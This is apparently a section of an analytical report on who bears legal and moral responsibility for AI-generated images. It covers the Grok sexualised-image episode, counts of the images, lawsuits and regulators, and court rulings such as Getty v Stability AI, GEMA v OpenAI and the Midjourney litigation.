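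Model-sharing sites have some of the power that the developer has lost. They can remove models, close accounts and require creators to say what a model is based on. The interviewers used a guideline informed by Civitai's safety rules, which barred models intended to depict minors, real people or illegal explicit content. It also advised creators to leave children out of the training data for any model that could produce sexual images. Rules about models are easier to enforce than rules about prompts, because a model trained to reproduce one woman's face is hosted on the site, where moderators can find it.

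Sites could also do the safety testing that creators find difficult. Schneider and Hagendorff needed only about 800 pictures per model to check for nudity and violence. A site could run a similar test on every popular upload and show the results next to the download button. It could add some neutral prompts, such as "a nurse" and "a chief executive", to show what kinds of people the model depicts by default. This would cost money, but much less than asking thousands of hobbyists to test their own models, which they would do badly.

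No site can monitor what people do with a model after downloading it, and creators who dislike a site's rules can go elsewhere. Six of the 19 creators shared some models only in private channels with people they trusted, and most of the group met mainly on Discord, a chat service. Their communities there had their own rules and could expel a member for copying another creator's model. They were much less strict about models that could produce explicit harm, unless the harm affected a member.

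## The sexualised images made with Grok

The largest test so far of the policy of holding users responsible came in December 2025 and January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to make millions of sexualised pictures, mostly of women. xAI's first response was to warn its users. The company runs Grok's image generator on its own servers, so unlike the developer of an open model, it can see what people make with it.

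### Sixteen days from launch to block

In August 2025 xAI gave its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, an adult setting called "spicy mode". In late December it built image editing into X, its social network, so that users could click once to have Grok alter a picture posted there. They could also send a request to Grok's account on X, which would post the altered picture publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the surge in requests to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over nine days Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs. Some of the women were famous and others seemed to be ordinary X users, one of whom posted "Immediately delete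 this" about a picture of herself.

At the start of January, X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This comparison leaves out the company's part, because a platform only displays an illegal picture that an uploader already has, while a Grok user might have had only an ordinary photograph before the company's software made the sexual image and published it. The warning also covered only illegal content, and many users may have believed, in some places correctly, that they could legally make a picture of an adult in a bikini.

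On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, as the Scottish political magazine Holyrood reported.

Conger and colleagues report that limiting the feature to subscribers significantly reduced the number of images. There is no similar evidence that the warning worked, and Grok posted an average of about 490,000 images a day over the period that included it. The limit may have worked partly because paying subscribers have more to lose from a ban. But it also meant that X was now charging for a feature that people were using to abuse others.

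X later said it had acted "promptly", but the block came on 14 January, sixteen days after the surge began on 29 December. That was slow for a company that could have switched the feature off at any time, though it would have been quick for a court or a regulator. During the delay, X's software was posting more than five pictures a second.

The block was also incomplete. When Conger and colleagues published their article on 22 January, Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Reuters found that Grok went on producing sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit pictures were still on the platform.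 Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reported in September that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned content. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok's image feature produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. Software classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. The researchers also found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, after checking by hand that the person was clearly under 18. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give an estimate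 of about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appear to show children.

With a random sample of this size, chance has little effect on the larger figure. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.007$$

or about 0.7 percentage points, which is roughly 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 pictures. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

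Mistakes by the software matter more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision, the share of flagged pictures that really were sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised pictures that the software flagged. If the two were equal, false alarms and misses would cancel out and the total would be right. At the extremes consistent with that score, the true total would be about 2.7 million if the software missed no sexualised pictures, or about 3.3 million if it raised no false alarms.

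The definition has an even larger effect. The Center counted any photorealistic picture that showed a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, in a sexual position, or with sexual fluids. It didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether the person had consented or whether the original was already sexualised. If a woman asked Grok to show her in a new swimsuit, the picture would count. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised pictures. The number of abusive ones must be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

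The same caution applies to the pictures of children. Musk wrote on 14 January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, according to HODL FM. This doesn't contradict the Center's estimate, because a picture of a child could meet the Center's definition without nudity. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that people generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. Some of the pictures may well have been illegal, but this claim goes beyond what the Center measured, because it didn't sort them by legality.

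Readers may question the Center's impartiality because Musk sued it in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Two other groups counted the images independently. Conger and colleagues used software to analyse 525,000 images and checked some of the results by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, covered more than 20,000 images.

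| Who counted | What they counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised, photorealistic images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |

Differences in definition probably explain much of the gap. Even the lowest share comes to 1.8 million images in nine days. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos take more effort to make than pictures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the forum took years to build its collection.

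### Mostly women, but not a measure of bias

AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. This suggests that the abuse mostly targeted women, but it isn't evidence that Grok's defaults are biased. An unbiased system would have produced the same result if 81% of the requests had been about women. When a user uploads a photograph of a woman, her gender is already given, so the model has no default to apply.

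Grok could still have made matters worse for women, for example by returning a more revealing picture of a woman than of a man after the same harmless request. That would be harm amplification as Hao and colleagues defined it. Testing for it would require matched requests about women and men, and the pictures each request produced. Counts of finished pictures don't separate the model's tendencies from the users' wishes. They also don't show what Grok draws for "a CEO" or "a nurse".

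The episode therefore doesn't refute Parraga and colleagues on their main subject. They wanted users to decide what counts as a fair mix of people in their own pictures, whereas Grok's users were making sexualised images of other people. Leaving decisions to users could fail badly at preventing such images and still be a sensible way to choose how a chief executive looks.

### What happened to the users

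xAI has taken action against many users. The company says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) gives these figures, which date from July. By the company's account, the reports led to nearly 250 arrests.

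An arrest is a severe consequence, but there was only about one for every 209 suspended accounts. The risk to a user could be higher, because one person can have several accounts and police investigations take time. It could also be lower, because the figures leave out everyone xAI never detected. People are deterred by the risk they believe they face, and in early January they could see Grok's account openly posting what other users had requested.

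NCMEC found that more than 90% of xAI's reports were useless because they lacked key information, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represents some of the victims, says that xAI left out the user information that police need to find offenders. NCMEC made its finding by early 2026, so later reports may have been better. If the rate had stayed at 90%, police could have used only about 7,400 of the 73,604 reports.

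This is a serious weakness in xAI's position, because a company that wants users held responsible for their images has to give the police what they need to identify those users.

Reports to NCMEC also do nothing for adults shown in the images. The Center estimates that pictures that appear to show children made up less than 1% of the sexualised images. A woman whose colleague used Grok to undress her in a photo can complain to X or the police, or sue him if she can find out who he is. xAI's figures don't show how many of the suspended accounts had made pictures of adults, so it is difficult to say how often those users faced the promised consequences.

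### xAI's case against a user

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he used Grok to turn non-sexual photographs into sexually explicit images, in breach of its terms of service. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the complaint as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

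xAI's account is that its safeguards refused what Harwood wanted and that he deceived the system to get around them. If this is true, he is plainly to blame, though it would still be reasonable to ask how good the safeguards were.

xAI is suing over its own losses, claiming that Harwood caused it "significant legal risk and reputational damage". Any damages would go to the company, and the children in the pictures would have to bring their own cases. Few individuals could pay for damage of that kind, so a favourable ruling might help xAI more by supporting its argument that users are the wrongdoers than by bringing in money.

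The evasion argument is also much less convincing for the January surge than for Harwood. X announced on 14 January that it would no longer let people use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. That would have changed little if Grok had already been refusing those requests, so most users who asked for such pictures of adults in early January probably didn't need to evade anything.

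X has nonetheless made the same argument about users in general. In its November 2026 statement, it said that people who tried to make sexual images of minors were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working to circumvent its safeguards, and that the authorities should prosecute them.

### The cases against xAI

The people and governments suing xAI allege that the company is responsible because of how it designed Grok, promoted it and described its safety. Most don't deny that the users also did wrong. The main American cases are below, and their allegations are unproven.

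| Who is suing | Main allegations | Latest step reported |
|---|---|---|
| Three Tennessee teenagers, later joined by plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin | Users made sexual images from real photographs of them as minors, and xAI profited from the feature | Amended complaint, 14 July 2026 |
| The city of Baltimore | xAI promoted Grok as safe while it generated sexual images of people without their consent | Complaint, March 2026 |
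| An abuse survivor in California | xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse as a small child | Complaint, September 2026 |
| Virginia and Oregon | Musk's companies weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users and misled the public about safety | Complaints, 23 November 2026 |

The Tennessee teenagers filed a proposed class action in California on 16 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026) explains that they rely partly on Masha's Law, a federal law that lets victims of child sexual exploitation sue for damages. They allege that the adult mode let users make explicit images of real children from uploaded photographs, and that xAI profited by restricting the mode to paying subscribers. Such a restriction can reduce abuse, but plaintiffs can also use it as evidence against the company.

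The teenagers' lawyers filed a broader complaint on the day xAI sued Harwood. It adds an allegation that xAI failed to share with the authorities enough information about a suspected offender, according to Michigan Public (2026). It also names Stability AI as a defendant.

In September 2026 a court refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action over Grok's images. The decision was procedural and didn't settle whether xAI is liable.

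The Californian survivor's suit differs from the others because it includes a claim about Grok's training data. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that xAI has denied responsibility in the victims' cases on the ground that users, not the company, generated the images. That defence does not answer the training claim, because users did not choose what xAI trained Grok on. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026), published when the survivor sued, reports that Musk denied knowing of Grok producing any naked images of minors. His denial concerns Grok's output, so it could be true even if the training allegation is too.

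Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer protection laws. Baltimore says in its complaint that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, according to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to bring Grok to tens of millions of new users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) lists SpaceX, which has since bought xAI, and X Corp. among the defendants.

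These cases may be easier to prove than a claim that xAI made the images. A court can compare what the company told the public with what it knew and did, without first deciding whether Grok or the user produced a picture. But consumer law mainly protects customers, and a woman in one of the pictures may never have used Grok. A state can ask a court to order better safeguards or impose penalties, which might protect her in future, but she may still have to sue separately for compensation.

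Some outside evidence supports the allegation that xAI neglected safety. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms at Grok had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would have had trouble testing a new editing feature and responding to millions of requests in a week, though it could still have built good filters.

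Courts outside the United States face the same dispute, including the High Court in London, where a claim concerns whether xAI is legally responsible for what its users make.

### What regulators have decided

Malaysia and Indonesia quickly announced temporary bans on Grok in January 2026. A national ban stops people who obey it from using the service for abuse, but it also takes the chatbot away from everyone who used it for harmless purposes.

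In the United States, 35 state and territorial attorneys general, including the District of Columbia's, sent xAI a letter the same month. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office, reports that they asked xAI to remove the existing images, take action against people who had made illegal ones, and let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content. That control would let some people refuse before anyone made a picture of them, but it would do little for someone without an X account or someone whose photograph another person had saved and uploaded.

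Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and had not reached a finding by its last update in October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator is examining whether X took proportionate steps to keep users from encountering illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

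The investigation covers X but not xAI, which Ofcom determined on 3 February was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom can therefore ask what X did about pictures on its network, but it has much less power over xAI, which built the generator. The case might not cover a picture that someone makes in a private app and sends to a victim's colleagues.

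On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had found that some pornography on X was available to people who hadn't verified their age, and X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said the fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, and made no finding on X's duties to children. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law on illegal content, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond.

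The European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act on 3 December 2026, the week that a separate EU ban on tools for undressing people in images took effect. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services and reduce them before harm occurs. Vergnolle found that X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports, although it had integrated Grok into the network. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

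Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, X could be at fault for failing to examine the editing feature properly, whatever its users did with it. If the Commission lets platforms leave integrated generators out of their reports, companies will have a reason to assess only the parts of their services that look safe.

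## Court rulings on who produced an output

xAI's defence in the lawsuits over Grok is that users generated the pictures. Judges have already considered similar defences in cases about song lyrics, cartoon characters and a photo agency's watermark. They had to decide whose act an output is when one party built the system and another typed the prompt.

A company is directly liable if it committed the unlawful act itself, for example by copying a protected picture. It is secondarily liable if someone else committed the act and the law holds the company responsible for helping, encouraging or profiting from it. A copyright owner can usually prove direct infringement without showing that the infringer knew about it, but secondary liability tends to depend on what the company knew, intended or could control.

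### The watermarks nobody wanted

Getty Images licenses photographs and displays them on its websites with its name in a grey band across each one. Stable Diffusion's training data included some of these pictures, and the model sometimes drew the band across new images, often with the name misspelt. One user who wanted a drawing of the northern lights kept getting night-time photographs with Getty's name on them.

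Getty sued Stability AI in London, and Smith (2025) gave the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* on 4 November 2025. Before the judgment, Getty had dropped its claims that Stability's training and the model's outputs infringed its copyright, but it still claimed that watermarks in the outputs infringed its trade marks.

A company infringes a trade mark only if the company itself uses the mark. The European cases that Smith applied define use as "active behaviour" and direct or indirect control over the act. Google didn't use a brand name merely by selling it as an advertising keyword, and Amazon didn't use one by storing a seller's perfume. Stability argued that its position was similar because it supplied a tool and its users made the pictures.

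Stability's barrister said that users had complete control of the model, but conceded when Smith questioned him that this was an overstatement. Getty's expert, Hany Farid, agreed that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control. But he pointed out that someone painting in Photoshop places every pixel, while someone who asks an image generator for a dog gets one only if its developer trained it on pictures of dogs.

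Smith accepted Farid's evidence. Stability had chosen the data for its later models and could have filtered out the watermarked pictures, but its own expert guessed that it had not. On its hosted services, Stability also checked finished images and altered prompts that named celebrities. Both sides agreed that no user would want a watermark, because it spoils the picture. Smith therefore found that Stability was "the only entity with any control in any meaningful sense" over when watermarks appeared.

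Stability's licence told users that they were accountable for their images, but Smith held that even reading and remembering it would not have given a user control over the watermarks. Stability also argued that prompts such as "news photo" fell outside the model's intended use. She replied that using a model outside its intended scope isn't the same as misusing it. A provider can't avoid responsibility for a fault just by labelling the ordinary prompts that trigger it as unsuitable.

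### How far the Getty ruling goes

Smith called her own findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty won on the strength of three example images, and only against early versions of Stable Diffusion that Stability has since retired. For two later versions, Smith found no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated a watermark. She couldn't tell how common the problem had been even in the early versions, although one American user reported a prompt that put iStock's watermark on more than half of his pictures. (iStock belongs to Getty.)

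Smith also made no finding about who is responsible for pictures that users ask for. Getty's lawyers had said earlier that when people prompt a model for child abuse images, those people commit the crime and Stability does not. Stability tried to use this statement. Smith agreed with the statement but saw an obvious difference, because a watermark can appear when nobody has asked for it. She thought users' sense of responsibility for an image might depend on whether they had deliberately sought it. Getty's claim over copied photographs might have forced her to say more about requested images, but Getty dropped it, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced those images.

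Who publishes an open model can also affect liability. CompVis, a German university research group, published the first versions of Stable Diffusion on its own download pages. Stability had paid for the computing power and announced the launch, but Smith held that it wasn't directly liable for those downloads, because funding or even commissioning someone else's act isn't enough for this kind of infringement. Stability trained and published version 2 itself, and she held it responsible for that version's watermarks even when people ran the model on their own computers. A developer that can no longer see or block what users do may still be liable for what it did during training.

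The parties' appeals do not seem to threaten the finding on control. On 16 December 2025, Smith (2025) refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Stability had mainly disputed the evidence of use in the UK and her view of how an average consumer would read a watermark. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains that Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission.

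Smith did let Getty appeal on a separate copyright question, whether Stable Diffusion is an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. She had decided that it isn't, because the model doesn't store them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) previewed the hearing. British lawyers call Getty's claim "secondary infringement", but it concerns dealing in infringing copies rather than responsibility for what users do. If Getty wins, importing such a model into the UK for business could be unlawful whatever anyone types into it, and the court wouldn't need to decide who controls the outputs.

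### Song lyrics and Ultraman

A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run them, so its models had largely determined the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

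This goes further than the Getty ruling, and the reasoning is sound, because someone who asks for a song by its title supplies none of the lyrics. If the user had pasted in the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to repeat them, it would be much harder to say that OpenAI had supplied them. Pictures often fall between these cases, because the user may choose the character, pose and setting while the model supplies the character's appearance.

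Two Chinese courts considered pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated pictures of Ultraman on request, using a model the company had bought access to from another firm. The court still found that the company had itself infringed copyright, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan and stop ordinary prompts from producing the character. It refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company hadn't trained the model.

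In the Hangzhou case, a platform let users fine-tune small add-on models on their own pictures and share the models. Some users did this with pictures of Ultraman. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had helped its users infringe but had not infringed directly. The court said the platform should have noticed such a famous character and had done too little to stop the infringement. It ordered the platform to pay 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the decision in December 2024.

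| Case | Disputed output | User's part | Provider's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getty v Stability AI, London | Watermarks on new pictures | Asked for an ordinary picture | Chose the data, trained the model and offered it | Directly liable, on three examples |
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich | Lyrics of nine songs | Asked for the lyrics | Chose the data, trained the models and ran them | Directly liable |
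| Ultraman, Guangzhou | Pictures of Ultraman | Asked for Ultraman | Offered another firm's model on its own website | Directly liable |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou | Pictures of Ultraman and add-on models for drawing him | Uploaded pictures, then trained and shared the models | Supplied the tools and hosted the models | Liable for helping users infringe |

The Hangzhou platform had the strongest case for blaming its users, because they had supplied the pictures of Ultraman as well as the request. The court held the platform liable only for helping them infringe, but its damages were three times those in Guangzhou.

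The company held liable in the Guangzhou case had not trained the model, but it could have refused the prompt. The case therefore fits poorly with the view that providers should be liable because they trained the model. It suggests that a company that builds someone else's generator into its own product may be liable for failing to block an image, even though it can't change what the model learned.

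### Who makes the copy in American law

American courts require "volitional conduct" before they find that a company directly infringed copyright. In practice, the company must have done something to cause the particular copy, beyond running a system that responds automatically to its customers. The rule goes back to a 1995 case, *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, in which someone posted Scientology texts online through an internet access provider. The provider's computers automatically copied the texts, but the judge held that this didn't make the provider a direct infringer.

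Lawyers often compare the provider of an image generator to a shop with a self-service photocopier, where the customer who presses the button makes the copy. The comparison fits when a user uploads a film still and asks for an identical picture. It is less convincing when the user types only a character's name, because a photocopier can't supply a picture that the customer didn't bring.

In his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia noted that a video-on-demand service responds automatically to its customers, as a photocopier does, but also chooses the content. A developer that trains a model on pictures of Darth Vader has made a similar choice, though a looser one, since it may have collected billions of pictures without selecting that character. The provider's claim to be passive is weaker still if its software rewrites the prompt to add details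 the user never mentioned.

Litigation against Midjourney in California is the main test of these arguments for images. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Disney and Universal argue that the outputs are Midjourney's own copies of their work, and that even if subscribers are the direct infringers, Midjourney is secondarily liable because it can keep protected works out of its training data and control what subscribers prompt.

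Some of the alleged outputs resemble the watermarks in the Getty case because users didn't specifically ask for them. Warner Bros. says that Midjourney produced its characters, such as Superman and Batman, from the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle", which names none of them. A user who typed this wanted superheroes, but not necessarily those ones, so Midjourney would have difficulty blaming that user for choosing Superman.

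How hard the studios had to work to get their examples also matters. The law professor Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, reports that Midjourney couldn't obtain the prompts that had failed to produce material used in the complaint. Without the failures, a few striking pictures show what the generator can do but not how often it does it. Suppose, with an invented number, that a vague prompt produces a protected character 2% of the time. Someone who tried it 100 times would have a chance of

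$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

or about 87%, of getting at least one. Smith dealt with a similar problem by disregarding watermarks that Getty had produced with prompts unlike those of real users. A court that only has to decide whether one copy infringes may not need the rate, but it would need it to judge how far ordinary users were responsible.

The studios have also sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the generator Hailuo AI. In May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss their claims of direct and secondary infringement, according to Bloomberg's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The claims were plausible enough to continue, but the judge didn't decide whether MiniMax had made the copies.

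### What *Cox v. Sony* changes

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court made one form of secondary liability much harder to prove. Sony and other record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it had been told were pirating music. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider isn't liable for contributing to infringement just because it knows some customers infringe and keeps serving them. The provider must intend people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

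Midjourney quickly relied on the decision. In July it asked for judgment on the studios' contributory infringement claim, arguing that it had neither displayed copyrighted material nor encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). It also argued that a provider isn't liable merely because some users exploit its service to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). In its reply on 25 August, Midjourney said that the studios' examples did not amount to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

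Midjourney has a good argument if its subscribers make the copies. A general-purpose image generator has many lawful uses, so it is hard to describe as tailored to infringement. But Cox only carried files that its customers had chosen to share, whereas Midjourney's model produces the picture. If a court decides that Midjourney itself makes the copies, it will be directly liable and *Cox* won't protect it. *Cox* therefore makes it more important who produced the output, because the studios have a weaker claim against Midjourney if the user did.

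The studios can still claim vicarious liability, another form of secondary liability. It applies to a company that can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it, whatever the company intended. Midjourney charges for subscriptions, and the studios say it can control prompts, so they have at least an argument. But under this rule, a provider's filters become evidence that it could have supervised its users, which might tempt companies to monitor less. *Cox* also weakens the incentive to act on reports of infringement, because a provider that ignores them now has less reason to fear a contributory claim.

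The Hangzhou platform might well have won under the American rule. The Chinese court held it liable because it should have noticed the infringement and did too little about it. After *Cox*, a copyright owner suing for contributory infringement in the United States would have to show that the platform encouraged users to train models on protected characters or designed the service for that purpose.

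### Section 230 and pictures made on request

The provider may have a different defence against claims outside copyright, such as defamation. Section 230 of a 1996 American law prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If someone posts a defamatory photograph on Facebook, the victim can sue that person but generally can't sue Meta for publishing it. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) contrasts carriers, which pass on other people's words, with publishers, which choose their own words and are liable for them. It argues that internet companies have long claimed to be either carriers or publishers, depending on which suits them.

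The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A user and a company can therefore both be content providers for the same picture. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports hot debate over how the law should apply to generative AI and sets out the view that the chatbot is the content provider. This argument seems stronger for an image generator, because the user may type ten words and the system generates every pixel.

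The case for immunity is strongest when a system mainly passes on what someone else supplied. Scroll.in explains that companies can plausibly claim immunity when a chatbot works like a friendlier search engine and shows its source. Image generators seldom work this way, but their providers can say that the user supplied the idea. The digital rights group EFF argued in a court brief on free speech that chatbot output reflects both the developer's choices, from training data to system prompts, and the user's instructions. This argument helps providers who claim that their outputs are protected expression, but it makes immunity harder to claim, because a company can't easily argue both that an image expresses its own choices and that it came entirely from someone else.

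In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court in California held that a website loses immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. This test can help to distinguish the cases. The site had required people looking for housing to state their sex and sexual orientation, among other things, and used the answers to match them. Merely providing a neutral tool, such as an empty comment box, wouldn't have counted as a material contribution.

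Suppose a user asks for a picture of a named mayor taking a bribe, and the accusation is false. The user supplied the defamatory part, so the provider has a reasonable claim to immunity, even though its model drew the scene. If the user asked only for the mayor at work and the model added the bribe, the provider would have almost no claim. When a user uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and asks for a nude, the user supplies her face and the harmful purpose. But the system creates the naked body, which is much of what makes the picture harmful, so immunity seems hard to justify.

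Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, so Midjourney can't use it against the studios' copyright claims. Courts disagree about whether a person's right to control the commercial use of her face counts as intellectual property. In 2007 the federal appeals court in California held that only federal intellectual property rights fall outside the immunity, which would leave most claims over the use of a person's face subject to it. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a newsreader, Karen Hepp, pursue such a claim against Facebook over an advertisement that used her photograph. A woman whose face appears in a generated advertisement may therefore have a better chance of overcoming Section 230 in Pennsylvania than in California.

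European courts don't apply Section 230, but in 2026 they also distinguished between passing on information and producing it. On 9 June a Munich court held that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries, which it distinguished from ordinary search results. The ruling is subject to appeal, according to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*. A week later the EU's Court of Justice considered the immunity that European law gives to companies hosting other people's content. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) explains that using an algorithm doesn't in itself remove this immunity, but a platform may lose it if the algorithm gives it control over what people see. If choosing the order of other people's posts can count as control, generating a new image arguably should too.

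### Whether the rulings share a rule

Providers may be responsible for anything that training added to an output without the user asking for it, while responsibility for requested images remains open. The Getty watermarks fit the first point well, and the false claims in Google's summaries probably would too, since people searching for facts don't ask for false ones. But that point rests on very few decisions, and trade mark law may not be a reliable guide to other kinds of harm.

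Courts in the GEMA and Guangzhou cases held the providers directly liable even though users had asked for the protected material. Those rulings make more sense if liability depends on who supplied the unlawful part of the output, rather than who requested it. In the GEMA case, users supplied the song titles, but the lyrics came from OpenAI's models. In the Guangzhou case, users supplied Ultraman's name, but his appearance came from the provider's website. In the Hangzhou case, users supplied his appearance too, and the court held the platform liable only for helping them.

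The EU's Court of Justice may soon adopt a broader test. In its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its news articles when answering questions. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice doesn't bind the court, proposed that a chatbot's provider should be responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has no credible and effective measures against them, according to CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

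If courts extended Szpunar's test to images, an app that sells fake nudes would fail outright because the abuse is its business. A general-purpose generator would be judged mainly on its safeguards. The test would suit the case of the stranger's photograph better than asking who supplied each part, because the harm comes from combining a real woman's face with a sexual body. The user would also remain liable, and the provider would have a reason to improve its filters rather than try to appear passive. But judges would have to decide how effective a filter must be, and the published test results for image generators give them little to compare.

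The extension is far from certain. Szpunar (2026) himself warns in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's consequences. The suits over Grok may test more directly whether a provider is responsible for an image of a real person that a user requested.

By the reasoning in the Getty case, the provider is clearly responsible for biased defaults. A user who types "a CEO" and gets a white man didn't choose that, just as the user who asked for the northern lights didn't choose the watermark. One difference is that some users are happy with the white man, while nobody wants a watermark. The larger difference is that Getty owned the name in the watermark and could sue over it, while the women left out of pictures of chief executives own nothing comparable.

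## Duties that laws place on providers and users

Courts hearing claims over generated images often have to decide who produced them. Legislators can avoid that question by giving each party its own duty. They can require providers to block sexual deepfakes, ban users from making them and require websites to remove them, so that one party's fault doesn't excuse another's. The European Union, the United States, Britain and China have all taken roughly this approach, but they rely on different parties.

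### Providers and deployers in the EU

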